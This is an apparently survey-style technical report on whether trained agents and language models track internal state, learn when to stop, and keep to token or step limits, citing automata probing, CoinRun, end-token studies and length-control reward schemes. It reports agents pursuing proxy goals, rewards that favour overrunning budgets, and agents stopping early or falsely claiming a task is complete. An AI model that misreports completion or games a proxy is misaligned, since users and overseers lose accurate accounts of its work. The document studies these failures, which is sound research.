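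Allchin traces much of the difficulty to whether the rule is a permutation automaton, meaning that no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. In such an automaton, no symbol erases information about the earlier state. Parity is an example, since a 1 swaps even and odd and a 0 leaves them alone. A machine that only checks whether the last symbol was 0 is not a permutation automaton, because its next state doesn't depend on its current one. Allchin generated 153 random automata with three to seven states and trained five agents on each. An automaton failed the test if the probe recovered, on average, less than half of the accuracy available above guessing. Of the 103 permutation automata, 86 failed, compared with 20 of the 50 others. The pattern held when Allchin moved the threshold or used a nonlinear probe. The sample deliberately included many permutation automata, so the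 overall failure rate does not apply to automata in general.

The proposed explanation is a problem of credit assignment. On parity, a single random symbol later in the episode makes even and odd equally likely, so the final reward contains no information about the agent's earlier choice. For a choice with s steps still to come, the learning signal is at most a constant times $c^s$, where c is the probability that the agent controls a step. With c = 0.5 and ten steps to come, $c^s$ is about one in a thousand. The bound assumes that the agent doesn't yet react to later symbols. If it does, the signal can exceed the bound. Allchin therefore presents this as a candidate mechanism, not as proof that the task is unlearnable.

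Agents rarely found a shortcut that earned high reward without encoding the state. Among the 106 automata that failed the probe test, the median score was 0.48 and only two reached 0.85. But a low score alone didn't show what had gone wrong. On a task that accepts sequences ending in 1000, the agents scored only 0.41 even though the probe gap was 0.62, so the network encoded the state and the agent still played badly. The agents also scored poorly on an automaton derived from a barcode checksum, but there the probe gap was 0.03, and the network seems never to have learned the state.

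### How far a modular counter resembles a cap

A coding agent that isn't shown a step counter has a similar problem to these agents, because it also has to keep track of something that accumulates over the whole run. If it is rewarded only at the end, the experiments give some reason to doubt that it will learn to count steps reliably.

The likeness is limited, though. Allchin's agents had no stop action, and the environment fixed the length of each episode. It also gave them the time remaining, which is what an agent facing a cap has to track. They needed a different count to decide which symbol to emit.

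A count towards a cap should also be easier to learn than a modular count. It never goes down, so "at the limit" and "past the limit" can share a state. The counter therefore merges states and is not a permutation automaton. An extra tool call at step 5 also brings the agent one step closer to the cap no matter what happens afterwards, whereas on parity one random symbol cancels the effect of an early choice on the outcome. The same is true of a spending limit, even when the cost of each call is unpredictable. By Allchin's proposed mechanism, the learning signal should therefore be better preserved, although the 20 failures among non-permutation automata show that this does not guarantee learning.

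Completion conditions are even less like modular counters, because a fixed bug usually stays fixed. The agents did learn tasks of this kind, such as completing authentication, fetching and submission in order, after which the automaton stays in its accepting state. They also learned all seven automata that Allchin extracted from records of real processes, such as loan applications and hospital billing.

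Showing the agent the true state even occasionally greatly improved its score and the probe gap. On mod-5, Allchin added an extra symbol at every step that identified the true state 10% of the time and was otherwise noise. The score rose from about 0.50 to 0.90 and the probe gap from 0.14 to 0.38. Also training the network to predict the extra symbol raised the probe gap to 0.47 and the score on the longest sequences from 0.61 to 0.80. By analogy, a harness that occasionally shows the step count might improve an agent's internal count more than reward alone, though the agent might still come to depend on the display.

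### A limited test on language models

Allchin also ported the tasks to Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, presenting each step as the text of a tool call. The models had to choose each symbol without writing any reasoning. Even when trained directly on the true state, they quickly lost track of it. On the mod-3, mod-5 and mod-7 counters, models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters recovered 48% to 62% of the available accuracy in episodes of 8 symbols, but only 13% to 25% in episodes of 24. In the longer episodes, the largest model did not do meaningfully better than the smallest.

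PPO with reward alone taught a model to reach a goal state and stay there, but made no progress on mod-5. On an easier version of mod-7, five of six runs came close to the best achievable score and then got worse, four of them falling below random play. Probes could still read the state in two collapsed models. Allchin found no run with both high reward and an unreadable state, partly because the untrained models already encoded some of the state in short episodes.

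Allchin calls this a feasibility check. The ban on written reasoning also limits how far the result applies to current agents, since a model that writes can keep a tally in its text and read it back later. Such an agent needs only the habit of updating and checking the tally, not an internal counter that lasts the whole run.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that learned the wrong completion condition in the video game CoinRun. The correct condition was reaching the coin, which gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode. When the researchers moved the coin away from its usual place by the end wall, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. The agent did respond somewhat to the coin, since it missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

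The researchers also looked at the agent's value estimates, which a part of the network called the critic produces during training. They compared 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. This suggested that the agent was heading for the wall, so they made the wall permeable to see whether it would stop there. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. The critic assigned high value to being at the wall, but the policy followed something closer to "move right", so anyone who read the critic's estimates as the agent's stop rule would have predicted the wrong stopping point.

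Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls such levels "distinguishing", because an agent that pursues the proxy in them can lose substantial true reward. The paper's theory shows only that training could produce a proxy-following policy when these levels are rare. In practice, the outcome depends on which rule is easier for the network to learn.

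The same paper tested this in three grid-worlds, in which a mouse looks for cheese or collects keys to open chests. With ordinary training on random levels, the agent followed the proxy until levels that distinguish it from the goal made up about 10% of training in two of the worlds, and about 1% in the third. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun therefore doesn't apply to every environment.

The proposed alternative is to minimise regret, the gap between the agent's return on a level and the best possible return on it. An adversary finds levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. An agent that pursues the proxy has high regret on distinguishing levels, so the adversary should keep choosing them until the agent changes. In theory, a policy within a small margin of the minimax solution is also within that margin of the best on any mixture of the available levels.

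In the maze with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of training levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training failed. The strongest version calculated the best possible return exactly and worked even when one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Methods that estimated the best return from experience were less reliable, and one of them did worse than ordinary training in the world with keys and chests. An adversary also can't select levels that never occur, unless it can create them by editing others.

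A harness can generate distinguishing runs for a step limit fairly easily by varying the limit. Completion conditions are harder, because somebody has to know whether the work was finished in each unusual case. The paper assumes that the reward is reliable in such cases. It also mentions work on describing the goal to the agent in words, and other work on having the agent ask an expert when its situation is unfamiliar.

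### What the end token teaches

Language models learn when to stop during ordinary training on text, because each training example normally finishes with an end token that the model learns to predict. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) asked how learning to predict this token affects the rest of the network. They trained pairs of small models on the same data, one with end tokens and one without, and tested both on sequences longer than those in training. A model without an end token can't end its own output, so they made both models write past the correct length and chose the endpoint themselves. This let them assess what the models wrote separately from whether they stopped in the right place.

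One task was to continue sequences of nested brackets of two types. The researchers measured how reliably each model preferred the right closing bracket in sequences ten times as long as those in training. All the models were perfect at the training lengths. On the longer sequences, in the simplest version of the task, models trained with the end token scored 0.60 and models trained without it scored 0.86. In two versions with deeper nesting, models trained with the end token scored 0.68 both times, while those trained without it scored 0.98 and 0.96.

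This may be because, in models trained with the end token, hidden states with the same open brackets were spread out by position in the sequence, forming what Newman and colleagues call "length manifolds". Beyond the longest training sequence, the states clustered at the ends of the manifolds or left them, and the models lost track of the brackets. Training to stop therefore produced a representation of length, but it was tied to the training range and interfered with other computation on longer sequences.

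The models trained with an end token could use length as well as the brackets to predict where a sequence would end. A bracket sequence can properly end whenever every bracket is closed, but the training data contained only long sequences, so the end token never appeared at an early point where all the brackets were closed.

Newman and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict whether a sequence could properly end at each position. On the long sequences, the probes were 90% to 97% accurate for models trained with the end token, and 92% to 100% for models trained without it, whose training data had no marked endings. A network can evidently encode the condition for stopping without having learned to stop, because the condition matters for something else it does. Here, a model has to track which brackets are open in order to continue the sequence.

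In a second task, SCAN, models translate commands such as "walk left twice" into sequences of actions. After training on outputs of up to 22 actions, recurrent models trained with the end token got 18% of longer outputs right, compared with 61% for those trained without it. Once the models with the end token gave it the highest probability, their hidden states stopped changing, and forcing them to continue mostly produced repeated or irrelevant actions. For transformers, the type of network behind current language models, the gap was much smaller (53% with the end token and 58% without). In German-to-English translation, leaving out the end token gave no consistent benefit. The researchers suspect that real text contains subtler clues to length, which both groups of models could use.

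The models were tiny by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show that today's language models have length manifolds. The more general lesson is that a model can learn to end at the right place by learning where endings usually fall. Newman and colleagues suggest that a better mechanism might resemble a checklist of which parts of the input the output has already covered.

*The Devil is in the EOS* (Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva, 2025) found the same kind of bias in the stopping decision itself, in larger models. It studied three image-captioning models that wrote captions of about ten words, like those in their training data. Further training that only lowered the probability of the end token raised the average to between 21 and 34 words on one test set. The longer captions described more of what was in the images, but also mentioned more things that weren't there. The models could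 evidently already describe more, but had learned to stop at the usual length. Simply blocking the end token during generation also produced long captions, but they were far less coherent.

### Looking for progress in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a chain of reasoning before they answer, sometimes tens of thousands of tokens long. An internal signal of how far along it is could help a model pace itself. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, tested three small models for such a signal, using about 25,000 mathematics questions. They divided each chain into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to predict which part a single hidden state came from.

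Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The best results for each model were as follows:

| Model | Chains of up to 16,000 tokens | Longer chains |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 30.7% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.1% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.9% | 21.2% |

The probes were trained only on the shorter chains. Their wrong answers were often close, and the best probe for Qwen3-4B was off by 1.1 parts on average. On the longer chains, that probe's average error nearly doubled, and the best probe for DeepScaleR did little better than guessing.

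Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues warn that even the better results may not show that hidden states encode progress. Each label is a token's position divided by the total length of its chain, so a hidden state that encodes only "this is token 6,000" allows a fair guess at progress if chains tend to be of similar length. Some of their simple baselines estimated progress from only position and typical lengths. On separate test questions with chains of up to 16,000 tokens, the best baseline for Qwen3-0.6B was off by 22.7 percentage points and the best probe by 19.2. The hidden states may therefore encode some further information, but counting tokens could account for most of the probe's accuracy.

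Chance also limits accuracy, because a model could continue the same half-finished reasoning at different lengths. The researchers measured this by generating eight continuations from each of 3,000 points. The progress values differed from their average by 2.7 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and 6.5 for Qwen3-0.6B. This spread is small compared with the errors of the probes and baselines, so chance isn't the main reason they do poorly.

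Planning a length in advance would be a stronger ability. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the total length of a model's reasoning from its hidden states at the start. They tested twelve kinds of problem on Qwen3-32B and a smaller model trained for these tasks, and the predictions were unreliable for most of them. Two apparent successes had a simple explanation. One was a task that asks whether a digit appears an even number of times in a list. The models go through the list item by item, so longer lists need longer reasoning, and the list's length is visible from the start. The predictions were poor in a task of finding paths through a graph, where the required length doesn't depend on the size of the input in this way.

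The same study probed for the final answer as the model reasoned. In the digit-counting task, the probe did no better than a coin toss until just before the last digit. One digit from the end, it gave the right answer a probability of 94% to 97%. Xu and colleagues call this a "myopic" planning horizon. A model like this could detect that it has finished without having represented how far away the end was. That would be enough to satisfy a completion condition, but much less help with a budget, which requires deciding what to leave out while there is still time.

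Results look better when a user has requested a particular length. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, trained models to write a requested number of words, and could then predict a response's length from the hidden state at its first token, but only from about the tenth layer onwards. At the last token, they could read the length of the finished response from the second layer. If the test prompts stated a target, as the training prompts did, the signal at the first token might be little more than the requested number. It would then differ from what Xu and colleagues looked for, which was how much reasoning a problem would turn out to need.

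### From reading a state to changing it

Probes for stopping are especially likely to detect position instead of progress, because almost anything that changes steadily over a run will correlate with progress. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tries to limit this problem in its probe for when a model settles on its final answer. The probe uses only the most recent sentences, because averaging over everything so far would let position influence the prediction. However, an individual hidden state may still encode its position. A more direct check would compare states at the same token position in runs with very different amounts of work left. A probe that can tell those states apart must be detecting something other than position.

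A probe that passes this check shows only that the hidden state contains the information. To find out whether the agent uses it, an experimenter has to change the hidden state and see whether the behaviour changes. One method is activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into another. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) applies this method to arithmetic problems, copying a state from a run with written reasoning into one that has to answer immediately. The model, the prompt and the way the model picks its words all stay the same, so any change in the output comes from the inserted state.

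Allchin ran a similar test, editing the network's activity along the direction the probe had identified, as though the automaton were in a different state. If the agent uses this information, it should switch to the action that suits the new state. Seven agents trained to predict the state did so in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits of the same size. Agents trained on reward alone gave mixed results. On a task that accepts sequences ending in 101, the rate ranged from 4% to 47% across five runs, and in two of them it was no higher than for random edits. The state was readable in those two networks, but the test showed no sign that it influenced the agent's actions.

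The equivalent experiment for a stop rule would be to find the direction that encodes the number of steps left, change that number from thirty to two, and measure whether the agent becomes more likely to take its stop action. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues didn't edit hidden states, so the signal they found could be a by-product of generating text, with no influence on when a model stops.

There is some evidence that a language model can get better at judging length without obeying length limits any better. Zhang and colleagues trained four models to count the words in a text, then tested whether they kept to requested lengths. On a scale of 0 to 100, one model's score went from 46.0 to 46.8 and another's from 40.9 to 40.7. When the researchers then rewarded the models for hitting the requested length, those that had first practised counting scored an average of 3.9 points higher than those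 that had not.

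## Can reinforcement learning teach a model to keep to a token limit?

Zhang and colleagues rewarded their models for hitting a requested length, but models also learn about length when developers don't intend to teach it. Training software usually stops each output at a maximum number of tokens. How developers score the outputs that hit this cap affects what the model learns about the limit.

### Scoring an output that hits the cap

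Most of the methods below use a form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several outputs for the same question, and a checker gives each one a reward based on its final answer. An output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Most recipes divide this difference by the spread of the group's rewards. Training makes an output's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

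An output that hits the token limit usually has no final answer, so the obvious choice is to score it as wrong. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns −1, and a group of four contains two correct answers, one wrong answer and one unfinished output. The wrong answer and the unfinished output both score below the group's average of 0, so training discourages all the tokens in both. This pushes the model to finish sooner. But *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, warns that this scoring can also penalise sound reasoning just for being long.

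The alternative is to mask unfinished outputs, leaving them out of the loss, as *ScienceIDE* does for agents. The model then learns only from outputs that finish within the limit. This can favour short outputs, as it did for the web-browsing agents trained with a cap of five steps.

A third option is a penalty that grows as the output approaches the cap. For an output y with |y| tokens, *DAPO* adds this term to the reward for correctness:

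$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\[4pt] -1 & |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

The penalty applies over the last 4,096 tokens (L_cache) before the cap of 20,480 (L_max), so it starts at 16,384 tokens. A correct answer of 16,000 tokens gets the full reward of 1, while one of 18,432 tokens has a penalty of 2,048/4,096, or 0.5, and gets 0.5.

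The slope gives the model more information than a single cut-off does, since training now favours a correct answer of 17,000 tokens over one of 19,000. It also brings back a mild incentive to give up. A model that has no answer at 16,384 tokens gets −1 if it stops there and answers wrongly. Using all the remaining tokens lowers the reward by 1, and a correct answer scores 2 more than a wrong one, so continuing to the cap raises the expected reward only if the chance of success is above 50%.

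On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, masking raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter model from 30% to 36%. The sloped penalty, added later, raised it from 38% to 41%. The techniques were added one at a time, so the gains might have been different in another order. These scores measure accuracy, not how often the model stayed below the cap.

### Tight caps and generous caps

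Whether masking helps seems to depend on how tight the cap is. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in stages, with caps of 8K, 16K, 24K and 32K tokens. At each stage, they compared masking unfinished outputs with giving them a negative reward.

At the 8K limit, where about 30% of outputs were too long at first, masking gave clearly better results than the negative reward. Its advantage shrank at 16K and had almost disappeared at 24K. At 32K the negative reward was better, by 1.2 percentage points on each of two competition tests and by 1.5 and 2.9 points on two versions of a coding test. Liu and colleagues explain that a negative reward adds a lot of noise when many outputs hit the limit, but mainly makes the model more concise when few do.

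They also tested the final models with a cap of 64K tokens, twice the longest cap used in training. The model trained with the negative reward still led by 3.0 points on the newer coding test, but only by 0.6 and 0.3 points on the mathematics tests. The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.7 points for scores on one of those tests, so the differences in mathematics could be due to chance. In *Part I*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared many training techniques in a single framework and likewise found that masking helped with short and medium-length reasoning but had limited benefit for the longest.

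The cap changed the length of the model's outputs. During the 8K stage, the average output shrank from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000 within roughly 600 training steps, and it did not grow again while the cap stayed the same. It did grow in the 16K and 24K stages, although those stages also used harder questions. The model is never given the cap, so it could adjust to a new one only through more training. It seems to have learned a typical output length that depends on its training conditions.

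### Interrupting the model

Another approach is to interrupt the model before it hits the cap. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) did this at a point between 10K and 12K tokens, chosen at random so that the model would learn to cope with different lengths. Their software inserts a message that time is up and ends the reasoning, and the model then writes its final answer.

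An interrupted output can still earn the full reward, much as in *SWE-Master*, where the harness submits whatever the agent has done so far. The model therefore practises answering promptly on a cue, but it has little reason to finish before the cue arrives. This seems closer to training the model to obey a stop request than to keep to a limit. Replacing the interruptions with a sloped penalty made little difference to accuracy and did not improve it.

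Some outputs still hit the cap. In earlier versions of the recipe, training typically became unstable once 10–15% of outputs did so. With the final recipe, the share stayed below 5% for over 90% of training in an 8-billion-parameter model, and below 2% throughout training in a larger one. Khatri and colleagues suspect that the larger model is inherently better at regulating the length of its outputs and also follows the interruptions more reliably.

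### Settling well below the cap

A model may end up using far fewer tokens than the cap allows if unfinished outputs get no reward. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a cap of 4,000 tokens and gave zero reward to anything longer. For nearly half the questions, all sixteen outputs got no reward at first, mainly because they were too long. Later, in runs that kept every question, the average output settled at around 2,000 tokens.

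*DLER* attributes this to easy questions. By the middle of training, the model answered up to 40% of the questions correctly on all sixteen attempts, usually with short outputs, and supposedly overfitted to them. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because when every output in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the model learns essentially nothing from those questions. They must affect training mostly indirectly, by leaving less room in each batch for questions that reward longer reasoning.

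The remedy in the full recipe fits this reading. It discards questions on which all sixteen outputs earn the same reward and draws new ones until the batch is full. With this change, the average length first fell and then rose again as the model used more of the 4,000 tokens. In any case, leaving some margin below the limit is sensible when lengths vary and every overrun forfeits the reward.

The final model kept its reasoning short when the token limit was raised eightfold, to 32K, for testing. It averaged 2,405 tokens across five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 7,747 before this training, and its accuracy was slightly higher on all five. Its average ranged from 1,634 tokens on one benchmark to 3,230 on AIME, so it had learned to work more concisely, not simply to stop at a fixed length.

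### Rewarding a requested length

To follow a limit that changes from one request to the next, a model needs to know what the limit is. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each training question, with the number drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with this reward:

$$r = \mathbb{I}(\text{correct}) - \alpha\,|n_{\text{target}} - n_{\text{output}}|$$

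The first term of the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The second subtracts α = 0.0003 for every token the output is over or under its target. If the target is 1,000 tokens, a correct answer of 500 or 1,500 tokens gets a reward of 0.85, while a wrong answer of exactly 1,000 tokens gets 0. The penalty cancels the reward for a correct answer when the output misses the target by about 3,300 tokens.

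This reward teaches the model to use the requested number of tokens even if it could have answered in fewer. For users who want an upper limit, Aggarwal and Welleck trained the model further with a second reward:

$$r = \mathbb{I}(\text{correct}) \cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha(n_{\text{limit}} - n_{\text{output}}) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

The clip function keeps the result between 0 and 1. With the same α, a correct answer earns 0.5 at the limit, 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens shorter and 0.2 if it is 1,000 tokens longer. The researchers wanted a gradual signal that the model could learn from, so the reward doesn't drop sharply at the limit. Going one token over lowers the reward by only 0.0003, the same as any other extra token while the reward is between 0 and 1.

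The formula gives wrong answers zero reward whatever their length, so the model has no incentive to stop on a question it can't solve. Training also included requests for exact lengths, where the reward does penalise long wrong answers, and this may have limited the problem.

The model learned to keep its reasoning within the requested length. An earlier method, S1, controls length from outside the model, by cutting off the reasoning at the limit or inserting the word "Wait" to prolong it. With 512 or 1,024 tokens, the L1 models were 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than S1, which often cut the reasoning off midway.

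### Reminders of the remaining budget

A model told its token limit only at the start has to keep track of its own length. *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the limit at the start and also inserts special tokens into the output as the model writes, to remind it of the budget. It always uses eight, spaced evenly over the budget, so the model gets a reminder every 250 tokens with a budget of 2,000 and every 1,250 tokens with a budget of 10,000.

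Training starts with imitation of existing solutions. Wen and colleagues gave each solution a budget equal to its length, rounded up to the next multiple of 50. Every solution therefore ends just before its budget runs out, and the model can't tell whether to stop because the work is finished or because the budget is nearly gone.

Reinforcement learning then sets budgets independently of how long a solution needs to be. The reward is a weighted sum, with 0.7 for a correct answer, 0.15 for the right format and 0.15 for length. For a budget B, the length part is

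$$\max\left(1 - \gamma\left(\frac{B - |y|}{B}\right)^2,\ 0\right)$$

where γ is 1 for an output within the budget and 16 for one that exceeds it. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, an output of 1,800 scores 0.99 on length, one of 2,200 scores 0.84, and one of 2,500 or more scores 0. The penalty for excess is thus sixteen times that for an equal shortfall, but even a large overrun costs only 0.15 of the total reward. If ignoring the budget raised the chance of a correct answer by more than about 21 percentage points, the reward would favour ignoring it.

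The gap between actual and requested length shrank faster and more steadily in training with the reminders than without them, which shows that reminders help during training. This result doesn't establish how closely the model follows them, but an experimenter could check by inserting reminders in the wrong places.

### A price on excess tokens

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, set a budget for the average length of outputs and choose it before training, so it never appears in the prompt. For an output of L tokens with task reward r, the training reward is

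$$r - \lambda \max\left(\frac{L - B}{B},\ 0\right)$$

The number λ, called a dual variable, sets the penalty for excess tokens. After each batch, the algorithm adds η(L̄/B − 1) to λ, where L̄ is the batch's average length, B is the token budget, and η is a small step size. This raises λ if the average is above the budget and lowers it if the average is below, within a range from zero to a fixed ceiling.

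With a budget of 2,000 tokens and λ = 0.2, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens earns 0.9. If the batch average stays below 2,000, λ falls to zero and the same answer earns the full reward. By design, the method allows long outputs on hard questions as long as short ones keep the batch average within budget. The ceiling on λ keeps a short wrong answer from scoring better than a long correct one.

Outputs within the budget are not penalized. When the researchers instead rewarded every token saved below the budget, the model's outputs collapsed early in training to extremely short, degenerate text. The reward caused the model to stop too early, as it did with the agents that learned to leave by the nearest door.

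### How a good average can hide overruns

Suppose a model has a limit of 1,000 tokens and produces ten outputs, four of 800 tokens and six of 1,100. The average is 980 tokens, which is below the limit, but 60% of the outputs exceed it.

Aggarwal and Welleck give a mean error of about 3% on mathematics. They average the output lengths before comparing them with the target, so outputs that are too long and too short cancel out. An appendix also gives the root-mean-square error, which avoids this by squaring each output's error before averaging. The table shows both measures for the exact-length model, before and after 500 more training steps.

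| Test material | Mean error | Root-mean-square error | Mean error after more training | Root-mean-square error after more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.0% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 10.0% |
| General reasoning | 21.2% | 31.4% | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| General knowledge | 40.5% | 42.6% | 23.6% | 33.5% |

On mathematics, more training nearly halved the root-mean-square error but barely changed the mean error, so the improvement would not be visible from the mean alone. More training also slightly reduced accuracy at the longer targets.

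A spread this large would matter a great deal if the target were an upper limit. Suppose output lengths follow a bell curve with an average 3% below the limit and a standard deviation of 18% of the limit. About 43% of outputs would then exceed the limit, and the average would have to be about 30% below it to reduce that to 5%. The exact-length model wasn't meant to stay below its target, so these overruns don't count as failures. But a user who needs a firm limit would have to request a length well below it.

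Wen and colleagues report a more useful figure, the percentage of single outputs that end on their own within the budget. These are the results on a set of 500 mathematics problems for the 1.5-billion-parameter model at different stages of reinforcement learning:

| Budgets used so far | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 6,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 only | 47.0 | 67.8 | 76.2 | 85.6 |
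| 6,000, then 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 | 86.8 | 95.4 | 97.2 | 98.6 |
| The same, then all four mixed | 79.8 | 95.4 | 95.0 | 97.2 |

The fully trained model stays within most token budgets, but about one output in five still overruns the smallest one. In the tests, the software cut off the reasoning at the budget and gave the model 50 more tokens to answer.

*LACONIC* trained models to keep their average output length within a token budget, but their averages on test benchmarks sometimes exceeded it. A model trained with a budget of 2,000 tokens averaged 1,556 on the easiest of four mathematics benchmarks but 3,976 on AIME 2024. A model trained with a budget of 1,000 averaged more than that on all four. Training keeps the average near the budget for the questions used in training, and harder questions lead to longer outputs on average. Each output was also capped at 4K tokens in training but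 32K in the tests, so the average of 3,976 probably includes outputs much longer than any the model could complete in training.

### Limits outside the training range

A model could learn to follow limits like those it saw in training without learning what a limit means in general. The published length measurements for *L1* don't show whether this happened, because their targets, from 512 to 3,600 tokens, all fall within the training range. The model can't have learned just one fixed length, though, because no single length would fit all the random targets.

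In *BudgetThinker*, a model kept to a 2,000-token budget in only 47% of cases after reinforcement learning with a 6,000-token budget alone, even though it had seen a range of budgets in the imitation stage. Compliance at 2,000 tokens rose to 86.8% after training on smaller budgets. The later model also had more training overall, and its compliance improved at 6,000 tokens too, so the smaller budgets may not explain all of the gain.

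The fully trained model's 97.2% compliance at 10,000 tokens is weak evidence that it generalises to looser limits than those used in reinforcement learning, which never exceeded 6,000 tokens. A model that has learned to be concise will rarely need 10,000 tokens for these problems, whether or not it takes the budget into account. Tighter limits are more informative, as are checks on whether the model uses extra room when a problem needs it.

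In *LACONIC*, Liu and colleagues trained separate models for budgets between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, and the smaller budgets generally gave shorter outputs. This shows that a developer can control output length through training. But changing the budget requires retraining the model, so the results don't show that a model can follow a new limit set by a user.

### New kinds of task

Length control carries over only partly to subjects outside the training data. The *L1* model was trained only on mathematics, and its mean length error was 3% there, 21% on general reasoning and 41% on general knowledge. The larger errors appeared mainly on knowledge questions with high token targets, where long reasoning is of little use. In those cases the model apparently stopped when it had an answer instead of filling the requested length. This is an error if the target is an exact length, but it would be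 acceptable under an upper limit.

The *LACONIC* model averaged 1,196 tokens across three tests of science, legal reasoning and general knowledge, 44% fewer than a model trained without the length penalty. Its average on each test was below its 2,000-token budget, but the model trained without the penalty also met that budget on the general knowledge test, averaging 719 tokens. The shorter style clearly transferred to these subjects, but the results don't show that the limit itself did. *BudgetThinker* reports results only for mathematics.

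There is even less evidence about agents that use tools. *LACONIC*, published in February 2026, lists dialogue, summarisation and code as areas for future tests, and Khatri and colleagues leave multi-turn and agentic training to later work. An agent's run consists of many outputs, each with its own end token, so a penalty on the length of each output could lead the agent to write shorter outputs but more of them. Tool results also use up tokens, and the agent often can't predict how many. A harness could remind the agent of its remaining budget after each tool call, but the agent would still have to leave room for results it hasn't seen.

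## Do agents stop when the task is finished?

A model can stay within a token limit without detecting whether its task is finished. Even an agent that can detect this may end its run early by accident. If the harness stops at any reply without a tool call, the agent can end the run just by sending the user a progress update halfway through the task.

### What the harness takes as the end

The thirteen surveyed frameworks that stop on a model's signal use different signals. Wang and colleagues report that CAMEL's loop ends when a message contains the phrase "CAMEL_TASK_DONE", while smolagents requires a call to a tool named final_answer. Of the three frameworks that rely on their own code, LlamaIndex waits for the workflow to return a stop event, Dify evaluates a condition the developer wrote, and Semantic Kernel stops after a set number of iterations, five by default. Many harnesses combine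 a signal with a cap on steps. Vercel's kit stops at a reply without a tool call or after 20 steps, and OpenHands allows up to 500 iterations.

The choice of signal affects how many tasks agents finish. Wang and colleagues tested four arrangements on two-step tasks in scheduling and customer support, with eight models and 576 runs per arrangement. A run "stalled" if the agent handed control back to a user who had nothing to add.

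| What decides whether the run goes on | Task completed | Ended by a missing marker | Ended by a false claim of completion | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A progress marker in the model's text | 40.8% | 22.7% | 1.6% | 33.3% |
| Whether the reply contains a tool call | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 45.5% |
| The harness checks the task's state | 40.8% | 0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| The same, with permission to use default values | 81.1% | 0% | 0% | 18.6% |

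False claims of completion ended very few runs. Far more runs failed because the agent stopped to talk, or omitted the marker when it did. In the last two arrangements, the harness sent a message telling the agent to continue whenever work remained, but this helped only if the message also let the agent fill in missing details with defaults. The user's messages in the first two arrangements also allowed this. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stop signal, because only the first arrangement included instructions for writing markers.

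### Can models tell what stage a task has reached?

The main experiment in the same paper used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to help a simulated customer. Wang and colleagues told the agents to end every message to the customer with one of four tags, to show whether they still needed information, were ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had completed the task. The researchers found the correct tag by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and reading its state.

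Of the eleven models that attempted all the telecom tasks, four usually left the tag out. The table gives the share of correct tags for some of the models that usually included it and for Claude Opus 5, which the researchers scored on 106 of the 114 tasks.

| Model | Work under way | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.3% | 67.5% |
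| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.7% | 63.6% |

(GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra often or always wrapped their replies in extra formatting that hid the tags from a strict parser. Their figures here ignore the wrapping.)

The older models were mostly late to report progress. Among the five models that did worst while work was under way, 82–90% of the wrong but readable tags from that period named a stage that the task had already left, and the rest claimed completion too early. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 were more accurate during the work but slow to report that it was finished. Excluding tasks that end with a transfer to a human, GPT-6 Astra never reported completion in 42 checks made after the problem was fixed but before the customer acknowledged the fix with words such as "thanks" or "it works". This may be sensible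 caution, since a customer can know things that the agent can't see. The delay also depends on the setting, since Claude Opus 5 chose the right tag for finished tasks 98.8% of the time in a separate scripted test.

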